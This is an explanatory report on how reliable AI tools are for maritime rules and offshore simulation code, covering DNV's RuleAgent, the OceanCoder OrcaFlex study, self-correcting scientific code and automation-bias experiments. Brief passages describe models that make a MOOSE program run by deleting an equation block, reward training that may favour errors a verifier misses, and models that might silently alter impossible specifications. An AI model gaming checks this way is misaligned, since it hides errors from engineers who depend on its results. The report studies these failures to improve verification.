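DNV's RuleAgent covers the society's rules for ships and offshore units, along with the standards, guidelines and recommended practices they refer to, according to its product page. The rule set has around 600,000 paragraphs on more than 30,000 pages. DNV found that standard retrieval methods were not accurate enough for it, so it built a search that uses the structure of the rules and, for some customers, data about the ship. The idea came from a trainee who had spent hours preparing at a shipyard before a senior surveyor told him that his notes applied to the wrong type of ship.

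RuleAgent also partly addresses the problem of editions. Its underlying database, DNV's *Rules and Standards Explorer*, keeps previous editions. According to DNV's user guide, users choose the set of rules and the edition before they ask a question. This should prevent the search from mixing editions, provided that the user knows which one applies.

Neither society includes an accuracy figure in its announcements or guides for these services. DNV warns that answers may be incomplete or inaccurate and that they are not DNV decisions. DNV also says that standard methods were inadequate, which suggests that it measured accuracy during development. Publishing the results would be useful to customers. DGEval can't substitute for these figures, because neither society lists the IMDG Code among the documents its assistant covers.

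Shipbuilders are adopting similar tools. PortNews' *China State Shipbuilding Corp trains specialist AI models for ship design* (2026) describes models that interpret technical rules, with engineers checking all the output. MarineLink's *KR, HD Hyundai Samho Complete AI-Powered Design, Analysis Project* (2026) describes a language model that Korean Register and a shipyard developed to search design documents. It doesn't give an accuracy figure either.

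### Errors that remain with the text available

An assistant can still use the wrong edition if the user selects the wrong one, the question doesn't contain a date, or the database lacks the latest amendment. A second language model could check whether each cited document is still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested such checkers on 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave each checker the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. In some runs they also supplied a record of replacements with half the entries deleted.

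The incomplete record made the checkers worse. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with a deleted entry each model caught.

| Checker | From the documents alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 13 | 0 |

The checkers apparently relied on the record over the evidence. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms about documents still in force. With a complete record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple database lookup. Keeping the list of amendments complete is therefore more important than adding a second model. People also have to produce the current text carefully. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models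 merged amendments into statutes exactly right only 50% of the time for single amendments and 21% for chains of them.

A missed exception is harder to notice than a wrong edition. Suppose a general rule allows a substance below deck, but a special provision elsewhere forbids it in a certain kind of packaging. If the search finds only the general rule, the answer will quote real text from the right edition and still be wrong. A reader cannot find the error by following the links, because they lead only to passages that the search found. Entire documents can also be missing. Until DNV adds international conventions to RuleAgent, an answer based on DNV's own rules may leave out a requirement from a convention.

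The model can also misread a passage it has been given. It may overlook the word "not", apply a per-package limit to a whole container, or treat two alternatives as if both were required. This happened in some form with the German statutes. Date-filtered retrieval led to the right conclusion on 83–87% of questions about law that had changed after the cutoff, but the reasoning was fully correct on only 46–51%. Some of the faults in reasoning may have been minor, because the marker could give partial credit and the 46–51% range counts only perfect marks.

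Finally, a citation may not support the answer, even when it points to a real passage. Retrieval largely prevents invented section numbers, because software can attach the actual location of each passage. In the same experiment, the models correctly identified all the necessary provisions on only 47–50% of the questions. Software can catch many invented values by checking whether a number in the answer also appears in the cited passage, but this check would miss a correct number used for the wrong substance or an exception that the answer leaves out.

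### A test with two editions of the Code

The most useful experiment would use licensed copies of Amendments 42-24 and 43-26. Researchers would ask models the same questions under five conditions: from memory, with web search, with retrieval from both editions, with retrieval from only the edition that applies, and with all the correct passages supplied. Comparing the results would show whether mistakes come from missing text, the wrong edition, poor search or poor reading.

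Many questions should concern rules that changed, with shipment dates in 2026, 2027 and 2028. For 2027, the question should state which edition the shipper uses, or the model should have to point out that either is allowed. *LexKairos* (2026) offers a good pattern for the simplest questions. It tests whether a model can give the date on which a version of a law took effect, identify the version in force on a given date, and decide whether a particular version was in force on that date. Harder questions would describe a whole consignment and ask where each container may go.

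Researchers should test models on far more stowage and segregation questions than they have so far, because a model would have to answer about 300 in a row correctly to show that its error rate is below 1%. They should also repeat each question in different words, because Thomas and colleagues note that models can give different answers to questions with the same meaning. Experts with no stake in the result should separately mark the conclusion, the edition, any missing exceptions and the citations. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, to test whether the model reports that the answer is missing.

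The classification societies could run a simpler test now. ClassNK receives questions about surveys every day, and DNV has a technical help desk. Each could give its assistant past questions that were not used to build it, compare the answers with its experts' replies, and publish the share of answers that were wrong or incomplete.

If models were nearly always right when given the correct passages but made mistakes when they had to search for them, improving the search would help more than improving the model. An assistant with reliable search could then handle routine questions. If models still missed exceptions when given every relevant passage, shippers would need coded rules or trained people for stowage and segregation, and could use language models only to find the text.

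## Language models that write engineering simulations

When an engineer asks a language model for a simulation program, nobody knows the right answer until a correct program has run. The engineer therefore can't look it up, as a shipper can check a model's answer about stowage in the IMDG Code. If the program stops with an error, the engineer at least knows there is a problem. It is worse when the program finishes but analyses a different structure from the one the engineer described, or reports the wrong result. When Xue and colleagues tested OceanCoder, about one in five of its programs ran but were wrong.

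### What the engineer specifies

Orcina's *Python interface to the OrcaFlex API* lets engineers build an OrcaFlex model by writing a program instead of using the menus. OrcaFlex is a finite-element tool, meaning it divides a line or pipe into short pieces and calculates the forces on each piece and how it moves.

One of the simplest tasks in OceanCoder's training data is a single mooring line in 100 metres of water. Its upper end is 12 metres below the surface and its anchor is 145 metres away horizontally. The straight distance between the ends is

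$$\sqrt{145^2+88^2}\approx170\text{ metres},$$

so the 200-metre line hangs in a curve. The engineer also specifies the line's diameter, its mass per metre, its axial stiffness (how strongly it resists stretching) and the stiffness of the seabed. OrcaFlex finds the shape in which all the forces balance and gives a tension of about 153 kilonewtons at the top. If a program made the line 190 metres long, OrcaFlex would solve that problem just as readily and return a believable tension for the wrong line.

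Larger analyses give a program more places to go wrong:

| Analysis | What the engineer specifies | An error that can still run |
|---|---|---|
| Mooring | Anchor and vessel positions, properties of each line section, vessel offsets | One section gets the properties of another |
| Riser (a pipe from the seabed to a floating unit) | Water depth, pipe dimensions, seabed stiffness, vessel motion, waves | The program reports stress at the top instead of where the pipe meets the seabed |
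| Lifting | Payload mass and volume, hoisting lines, speed and duration of each stage | The simulation ends before the payload lands |

### Training from 120 base cases

Xue and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. Experts designed ten base cases in each of 12 categories, and software varied the numbers to make 100 examples of each base case. The 12,000 examples therefore contain only about 120 different arrangements of parts and analysis steps.

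The software chose values within limits set by the experts, so that depth, end positions and line length were compatible. It used the same values for the task description and the program, so the two always matched. The team then ran every program in OrcaFlex, reloaded the saved model and checked its settings before adding the example to the training data.

After training on these examples, the model practised on 150 requests from the same sources. It wrote four programs for each request, and each program earned a reward:

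| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The code fails a check of format, syntax or safety |
| 0.1 | The code passes those checks but does not run or save usable files |
| 0.4 | The program runs but fails an engineering check |
| 1 | The program passes every check |

Training then made the model more likely to write programs that scored above the average of their group. For program $i$, the advantage is

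$$A_i=r_i-\frac14\sum_{j=1}^4 r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose three programs run but are wrong and the fourth crashes. Their rewards average 0.325, so the first three have an advantage of 0.075 and the crash has one of −0.225. If only fully correct programs earned a reward, all four would have an advantage of zero, and comparing them would teach the model nothing.

Training with graded rewards raised the share of correct programs from 46.8% to 51.4%, while all-or-nothing rewards left it at 46.5%. The reported variation reflects only repeated tests, not repeated training, so chance in the training runs may explain part of this difference.

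The number of programs that ran but failed a later check fell from 150 to 127 of the 665 test tasks in the first round of testing, even though a wrong program received a reward of 0.4. Such a reward might seem dangerous because a crash is a safer failure than a wrong program that runs.

### Checks on inputs, analysis and outputs

The engineering checks have three layers:

- **Inputs.** The verifier reloads the saved OrcaFlex model and compares its geometry, properties, connections and loads with the specification. It uses the saved model because that file records the settings the solver actually used.
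- **Analysis.** The verifier confirms that OrcaFlex found an equilibrium or simulated the whole period, and that a lifting operation went through all its stages.
- **Outputs.** The verifier checks that each result is the requested quantity, from the right place and time. It recalculates results from the saved files where it can and compares them with a reference solution.

A program has to pass all three. The permitted error depends on the quantity being checked. For lowering tasks, it is 5% for the peak contact force and 0.010 seconds for the time of first contact. When the team tried shorter time steps on a base case, the time of first contact changed by up to 0.0055 seconds, so a much stricter limit on it would have penalised programs for ordinary numerical error.

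### Results on 665 tasks

Each model had one attempt per task, with no chance to see an error message and try again. Xue and colleagues repeated the whole test three times and averaged the results.

| Model | Programs that ran | Programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-6 Sol | 27.5% | 7.8% |
| OceanCoder, trained on examples only | 69.2% | 46.8% |
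| OceanCoder, final version | 70.5% | 51.4% |

OceanCoder's overall score combines three very different kinds of task. In 352 tasks, only the numbers differ from a familiar case. In 237, the structure itself changes, for example through an extra support or a line section with different properties. The other 76 are engineering cases, 58 based on OrcaFlex examples and documentation and 18 on published offshore projects. The counts below are for the final version in the first round.

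| Kind of task | Tasks | Ran | Correct | Correct, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed parameters | 352 | 344 | 314 | 88.8% |
| Changed structure | 237 | 123 | 27 | 11.3% |
| Engineering cases | 76 | 4 | 3 | 3.5% |

The overall score of 51.4% therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. It would be about 35% if the three kinds of task counted equally.

Of the programs that ran, 91% were correct for familiar structures but only 22% for changed ones, so a completed run is good evidence of correctness only when the structure is familiar. An engineer who learned to trust the tool on routine variations would trust it far too much on the first unusual job.

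On tasks with changed structures, OceanCoder solved 27 of 57 in three pipeline categories and none of the 180 in the other nine categories. The gap between tasks with new numbers and tasks with changed structures was largest for lowering a payload on two lines, where the final version solved all 30 of the former and none of the 20 latter. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on changed structures only from 10.7% to 11.3%.

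### A payload that landed early

The lowering program mentioned earlier, which had altered line properties, came from the version of OceanCoder trained only on examples. The task was to lower a 65-tonne payload on two winch-controlled lines.

| Quantity | Specification or reference result | OceanCoder's program |
|---|---|---|
| Line diameter | 70 mm | 55 mm |
| Line mass | 18 kg/m | 11 kg/m |
| Axial stiffness | 210 MN | 120 MN |
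| First seabed contact | 36.01 s | 35.08 s |
| Peak contact force | 75.6 kN | 103.8 kN |
| Deepest penetration | 59 mm | 90 mm |

Contact came 0.93 seconds early and the peak force was 37% too high. The softer lines probably explain most of the early contact. A line of length $L$ under tension $T$ stretches by

$$\Delta L=\frac{TL}{EA},$$

where $EA$ is its axial stiffness. The payload displaces 24 cubic metres of water, so each line carries about 200 kilonewtons once it is submerged. A 75-metre line would stretch about 7 centimetres at the specified stiffness and 12 at the wrong one. The payload would hang about 5 centimetres lower, and since it descends about 6 centimetres a second, it would land roughly 0.8 seconds early.

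The wrong values were plausible, but described a thinner, lighter and less stiff line than the one specified. The same diameter and stiffness appeared in other incorrect lowering programs. The training data contain realistic sets of line properties, so the model may have copied one of these instead of using the requested values. The final version used the specified lines and matched the reference results.

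Another program modeled its mooring correctly but gave the wrong sign for the restoring force, which pulls a displaced vessel back. It reported +607.23 kilonewtons in the requested direction instead of −607.23. The error would not matter to an engineer who needed only the size of the force, but in a later calculation of the vessel's motion, it would make the mooring push the vessel further away.

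In a third case, the model failed to simulate a four-point mooring in which each line had a short end section 7.5% softer than the rest. The version trained only on examples mixed up the line sections and calculated restoring forces close to zero, instead of the reference solution's 623 to 1,027 kilonewtons. The final version's program crashed. A short, slightly softer section should hardly affect the physics, so the model probably had difficulty writing a program for a line with several sections.

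### The audit of 100 programs

To test the verifier, Xue and colleagues had 100 programs from the examples-only version inspected by hand; 48 were correct and 52 were wrong. The table compares each automatic check with the manual results.

| Check | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | 22 | 0 |
| The program runs and its inputs are right | 6 | 0 |
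| Raw outputs match the reference | 0 | 13 |
| All three layers | 0 | 0 |

Of the 70 programs that ran, 22 were wrong. Sixteen built the wrong model, which the input checks detected, and six extracted the wrong result. Comparing raw outputs caught every wrong program but also rejected 13 correct ones, mostly because of differences in labels with no physical meaning. Two others gave equivalent directions on opposite sides of the 0°/360° boundary.

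The perfect agreement is impressive, but only 22 of the 52 wrong programs tested the engineering checks, which is too few to rule out an occasional miss. The other 30 never ran, so any check would have rejected them. None of the 11 engineering cases in the audit ran either, so the verifier's ability to judge them is largely unknown.

Another limitation is that the audit used the version from before reinforcement learning. The final version was trained on this verifier's rewards, so if the verifier misses certain errors, training may have favoured programs that contain them. An audit of the final version would be more informative.

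The output checks are also limited in practice because they need a reference solution, which exists for every benchmark task but not for an engineer's new design. The input and analysis checks are easier to reuse because they need only a machine-readable specification.

### How far the comparison with ChatGPT goes

The same team designed the training data, the benchmark and the verifier. OceanCoder was trained on the benchmark's 12 categories and program format, while ChatGPT-6 Sol was given only the task and a common instruction. Both Qwen models scored zero because their programs referred to OrcaFlex objects or settings that do not exist. The comparison therefore measures familiarity with OrcaFlex, a commercial program, as well as engineering ability. It does not show how ChatGPT-6 Sol would perform with the OrcaFlex manual and a chance to correct its errors.

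OceanCoder's tasks also supply every important value, whereas an engineer in a design office may have to choose the seabed stiffness, decide which storm matters or notice that a client's line length can't be right. The test therefore mainly measures whether a model can turn a complete specification into a faithful program. A high score would be useful, but only limited evidence of physical reasoning.

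Finally, the test is verification only, because the reference results come from OrcaFlex. If OrcaFlex's seabed model were too stiff for the real clay at a site, both the reference and any program that matched it would predict the wrong landing force.

### When a model can run and correct its program

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) let models test and revise their own code. The 17 tasks are harder than those in Mohammadzadeh's *FEM-Bench* (2025) and include plate bending, permanent deformation of metal and the vibration of solid structures. The models write ordinary Python functions from a detailed specification, so they don't need to know how to use a commercial simulator.

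General models did much better here than on OrcaFlex. In a single attempt without running the code, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct function 87.1% of the time. The models and tasks differ from those in OceanCoder's test, but the result makes it less likely that general models fail at OrcaFlex mainly because they don't understand mechanics.

Letting models run and revise their code helped more often than it hurt. DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 32.9% to 65.9% in a simple setup that let it run Python. Across six models and 17 tasks, this setup improved 41 of the 102 model-task combinations and made 12 worse.

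The models remained inconsistent, however. Hamdi and colleagues ran each task five times and estimated the chance that three attempts would all succeed. If $c$ of the five attempts were correct, the estimate is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}.$$

If a model solves a problem in three of five attempts, three attempts drawn at random from those five have a 10% chance of all being correct, though at least one must be. Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of three successes. The higher figure is useful only if someone can tell which program is correct.

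Language models often failed to catch errors in the simulation programs they wrote. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that models had submitted after having the chance to test them. In 73% of cases, the tests left out relevant conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. In 70% of cases, the tests relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have, and in 28.5% they repeated the program's own mistake. These percentages are approximate because language models classified the cases, and the first three classifiers agreed completely on only 104 of the 249.

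A separate tester may help. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source, the chance of three successes in three attempts rose to 88.8%, the highest in the study. The tester still approved six wrong programs out of 85. Hamdi and colleagues did not let either model run and revise its own code alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the second model.

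### Why fixing error messages is not enough

Fluid simulation shows a much larger gap between running and being right. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EasyFoam*, tested systems that write and repair simulations for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulator. The 100 tasks included rising bubbles, pumps and flow around a wing. Their own system did best:

| Requirement | Tasks passed out of 100 |
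|---|---|
| The whole workflow ran | 72 |
| The calculation was numerically sound | 62 |
| The requested results met the physical criteria | 7 |
| All three | 6 |

Of the 56 tasks that were numerically sound but failed on the results, 51 produced the requested quantities, but at least one was too far from the reference. The three rival systems had no accepted tasks, even when Yin and colleagues doubled the permitted errors.

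These systems might score considerably higher with a stronger current model. All of them used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a version of that model had the lowest single-attempt score in Hamdi and colleagues' test.

The more general finding is that repair helped workflows run more than it helped them produce acceptable results. On 63 easier tasks, allowing the system to repair its work raised the number of completed workflows from 51 to 63, but the number of accepted results only from 31 to 35. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that agents could more easily fix errors that produced a clear message, which may explain the difference. A wrong line stiffness produces no message, so it may be harder for an agent to fix.

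Repair can even remove the physics. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, studied programs for MOOSE, a simulator in which each block of the input file adds a known term to the equations. For a substance spreading through a material, the intended equation might be

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}-\nabla\cdot(D\nabla c)=s,$$

where $c$ is the concentration, $D$ controls how fast it spreads and $s$ is the source. If the block for the first term contains an undefined name, a model can stop the error by deleting the block. The program then runs, but it calculates the final steady state instead of how the concentration changes over time.

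After repairs based only on error messages, 39–40% of the 220 test cases ran but did not match the intended physics closely enough. Song and colleagues then had software rebuild the equations from each program and report any differences from the intended equations, which reduced the share to 28–31%. A program could count as having run even if it only started to solve.

The equation check would also miss some important errors. It gives little weight to wrong numerical values, which were the only kind of error in 12.5% of the faulty first attempts. OceanCoder's lowering program belongs in this group, because its lines were wrong even though its equations were right. The model also derived the intended equations from its own reading of the request, so the check could miss a misunderstanding at that stage.

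### Does specialised training cure weak physical reasoning?

OceanCoder shows that training can teach a small model to use OrcaFlex and reliably apply new numbers to familiar structures. It doesn't show that the model learned to reason about a new structure, but the experiment was not a fair test of whether it could. The examples came from only 120 base cases, and reinforcement learning used requests from the same sources, so the model had little practice in adapting a design.

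Better feedback might also help. OceanCoder's reward of 0.4 is the same whether a line is too soft or a force has the wrong sign, so the model has to learn the cause from many examples. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with several kinds of answer about the same structures. Training on rankings raised accuracy from 0.25 to 0.86 in finding the storey that deforms most, on buildings taller than those in training. Training on pass-or-fail answers taught the models nothing about where the deformation was. This is encouraging for specialised training, although the models answered questions about structures rather than writing simulation programs.

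Another option is to give the language model less to do. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026), the model fills in a structured specification and writes code only for unusual shapes. It produced a usable shape in nine of ten custom cases. For routine mooring or lifting analyses, this design seems safer than generating a whole program, because an engineer can check a short list of properties more easily than 200 lines of code. The model could still enter 120 meganewtons instead of 210, but the mistake would be visible in the list. The approach is less suitable for a new structure that the specification does not cover.

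### An experiment with new structures

The most useful experiment would compare OceanCoder with a leading general model, giving both the OrcaFlex manual, the same computing budget and the ability to run and revise their programs. Both would also do the tasks in a single attempt, to show how much revision helped. Engineers outside the OceanCoder team should write the tasks and reference solutions.

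Researchers could train one version of OceanCoder on more numbers for the existing 120 cases and another on the same quantity of examples from many more structures, then test them on types of structure absent from both training sets. If the second version did much better, the present weakness would come mainly from narrow training data. If both failed, more examples of this kind would probably not solve the problem.

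Some tasks should test physical reasoning more directly. One could require a model to predict whether a softer line makes a payload land earlier or later before it runs the simulation. Others could contain an impossible specification, such as a line too short to reach its anchor, to test whether the model reports the problem or changes a number without reporting it. Asking for the same analysis in a table and in prose would help separate copying errors from reasoning errors.

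The main result should be the share of completed runs that are wrong, reported separately for familiar and new structures. A tool that crashes on half of all new structures but is nearly always right when it runs would save engineers time at little risk. If a tool always ran but was wrong one time in five, engineers would have to check every program fully, which could take as long as writing it. For a few tasks, researchers should also compare the results with wave-tank tests or measurements at sea.

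## What a human check catches and what it misses

When an engineer signs off a mooring analysis or a shipper signs a dangerous-goods declaration, the signature protects people only if the signer would notice an error. Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the output, but others can't be found by reading it more carefully.

### The case for human approval

An engineer often knows facts that nobody entered into the tool, such as that the client moved an anchor last week. People and programs also tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. People can also be held accountable, which gives them a reason to take care. Thomas and colleagues found the models they tested unreliable on dangerous-goods stowage, segregation and the text of the rules, so they call for trained practitioners to oversee the answers.

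How much approval helps depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a share $p$ of a tool's outputs is wrong and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those, the share of outputs that are wrong and still get approved is

$$p(1-c).$$

If 10% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 1% of all outputs are errors that get through. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, that figure rises to 8%. There seems to be no good measurement of the share of errors that marine engineers catch when they use machine-learning tools. The best evidence comes from a shipping accident and from experiments in other fields, mainly medicine.

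### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship's satellite receiver and autopilot were conventional and used no learned model, but the official US investigation report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes in detail how checks can fail.

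About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and compass heading without accounting for drift. It chirped for one second and showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot could not detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimated position. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours.

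The crew did have checks, but the main ones depended on the same faulty information:

- The master required the officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots always agreed with the map on the console.
- An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the cable was loose, both used the same compass and speed readings, so they stayed almost identical.
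- The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

The crew had independent sources of information. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The depth alarm could have warned the crew perhaps 40 minutes earlier, but it was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3. Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water ahead, and the second officer did nothing about either. He had also told the master that he had seen the next buoy. He had not seen it, but the GPS showed the ship on track.

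His behaviour fits automation bias, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also involves discounting information that contradicts the automated output. The NTSB blamed poor training and faults in the design of the bridge system as well as the officers. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable service may have convinced the officers that they no longer needed a second source. Any reliable tool carries this risk, because people who rarely see it fail have little reason to keep checking it.

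### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

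Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 20). If the scores are averages over all six cases, the drop on the three cases with errors was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

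Members of the public seem even more trusting. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments and secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the AI followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. These people had no professional duty to be right, so an engineer should catch more of the errors.

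Some changes to the review process do help:

- In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of them with planted errors. Some also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.
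- In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback on each answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.
- Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested emission figures against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to enter the correction themselves. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

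Bonuses had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so the feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment may have mattered more than the money, although the tasks were too different to be sure. Engineers rarely get immediate feedback, since a mooring line with the wrong properties may hold for years. The finding about corrections is easier to apply. If approving an analysis takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the form will discourage people from reporting errors.

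### Whether expertise protects

A reasonable objection to this evidence is that many participants knew little about the task and had little reason to care about it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fit their work. Studies that did find the bias in experts doing their real tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

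*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) supports this view. Pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images and then saw advice from an AI system that was not a language model. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. In another 29, the advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% somewhat understates how likely wrong advice was to mislead them, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

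*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gave a much worse result. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

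Expertise therefore helps, but it is not a reliable defence. Unlike the participants in the other experiment, the pathologists committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's advice, which gave them something to compare it with. This may help explain the gap between the two experiments, but they can't show that it does, since the tasks and the advice also differed. An engineer can make a similar comparison by writing down an expected tension before opening the results.

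### Errors a reader can see

A reader judges an output against what they expect, so they can notice only errors that are large compared with the uncertainty in that expectation. An engineer who expects a mooring tension between 50 and 200 kilonewtons will immediately spot a value of 103,000, but has no reason to question 124 when the right answer is 103.

| Error | How it looks to a reader | What reveals it |
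|---|---|---|
| Tension of 103 meganewtons instead of kilonewtons | A thousand times too large | Reading the result |
| Force with no unit or direction | Incomplete | Reading the result |
| Anchor above the seabed | Odd in a picture of the model | Plotting the model |
| Stiffness of 120 meganewtons instead of 210 | Normal | Comparing the saved model with the specification |
| Stowage rule from an expired edition | Genuine rule text | Opening the edition in force |
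| Load for a wind speed outside the training range | Normal | Checking the range, then running the full simulator |

Catching the last three errors requires an independent source or method, one that does not share the mistake. Asking a language model to review its own program is therefore a weak check, as is rerunning the simulation from the same input file. Such checks can take real effort and still repeat the error, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did.

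### Checking a mooring tension by hand

A short calculation can be an independent route. One of the cases behind OceanCoder's training examples is a single mooring line in still water. Xue and colleagues give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Line length $L$ | 145 m |
| Mass per metre $m$ | 95 kg/m |
| Diameter $d$ | 90 mm |
| Vertical distance between the ends $h$ | 72 m |
| Horizontal distance between the ends | 110 m |
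| Tension at the top $T$, from OrcaFlex | 103.14 kN |

Part of the line lies on the flat seabed, and the rest hangs in a catenary, the curve a flexible line forms under its own weight. The checker uses the reported tension to calculate how far apart the line's ends would have to be.

1. Find the weight of a metre of line in water, which is its weight in air minus that of the seawater it displaces. With seawater at 1,025 kg/m³,

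$$w=\left(m-\rho\frac{\pi d^2}{4}\right)g\approx(95-6.5)\times9.81\approx868\text{ N/m}=0.868\text{ kN/m}.$$

2. Find the horizontal tension $H$. The hanging part is level where it meets the seabed, so the tension there is $H$. It increases by $w$ for every metre of height:

$$H=T-wh\approx103.14-62.47\approx40.7\text{ kN}.$$

3. Find the length of line that hangs:

$$s=\sqrt{h^2+\frac{2hH}{w}}\approx109.24\text{ m}.$$

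4. Find the horizontal distance that the hanging part covers:

$$x=\frac{H}{w}\,\text{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{wh}{H}\right)\approx74.17\text{ m}.$$

5. Add the part on the seabed, which is $L-s$ or 35.76 metres:

$$(L-s)+x\approx35.76+74.17=109.93\text{ m}.$$

The distance calculated from the reported tension is within 7 centimetres of the specified 110 metres. Solving the same formulas for exactly 110 metres gives a tension of 103.4 kilonewtons, which differs from the reported value by about 0.2%. Small differences are normal because the formulas ignore stretch and OrcaFlex divides the line into segments about 2 metres long.

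The check is more informative when the program is wrong. The table shows roughly what tension a program would report after each of three mistakes, and what distance the check would then give if the engineer used the correct specification.

| Mistake in the program | Reported tension | Distance from the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103 kN | 109.9 m |
| Line 140 m long instead of 145 m | 124 kN | 115 m |
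| Mass of 85 kg/m instead of 95 kg/m | 92 kN | 106 m |
| Axial stiffness of 400 MN instead of 800 MN | 103 kN | 109.9 m |

All four tensions look believable. The check exposes the wrong length and the wrong mass, because each puts the distance off by several metres, but it misses the wrong stiffness. The line stretches by only about 1 centimetre at the specified stiffness and 2 centimetres at half that stiffness, which barely affects the tension in still water. Only inspecting the model's settings would reveal the mistake here. In a lowering operation or a tight mooring, the same mistake could matter a great deal.

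The formulas also assume that part of the line rests on a flat seabed and that there is no current. They can't confirm the peak tension in a storm, when the vessel moves and the line drags through the water, so engineers often run the still-water case first. If that case fails the check, the storm results are unreliable too.

### A sequence of checks for one decision

No single check catches every kind of error, so a safety-critical decision needs several. The sequence below is for one decision that relies on a learned tool, though some tools don't need every step. The times are rough estimates for a moderate-sized mooring analysis.

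1. **Consequence of error.** Before looking at the output, the engineer writes down what would happen if it were wrong, and roughly what answer to expect. This prevents a casual check of an important number. It takes a few minutes, but a mistake here weakens every later step.
2. **Input range.** The engineer compares each input with the range of the tool's training data. This catches out-of-distribution inputs. It takes minutes if the developers published the ranges. If they did not, the engineer may have to run the full simulator, which takes hours or days. Conditions that the tool has no input for, such as wave direction, need a separate look.
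3. **Rule edition and source text.** The engineer opens the official document, confirms that the edition applies on the relevant date, and reads the passage with its exceptions. This catches invented clauses and outdated rules. The cost is a licence for the text and perhaps half an hour for each rule. An exception in a distant chapter can still escape someone who doesn't know the document well.
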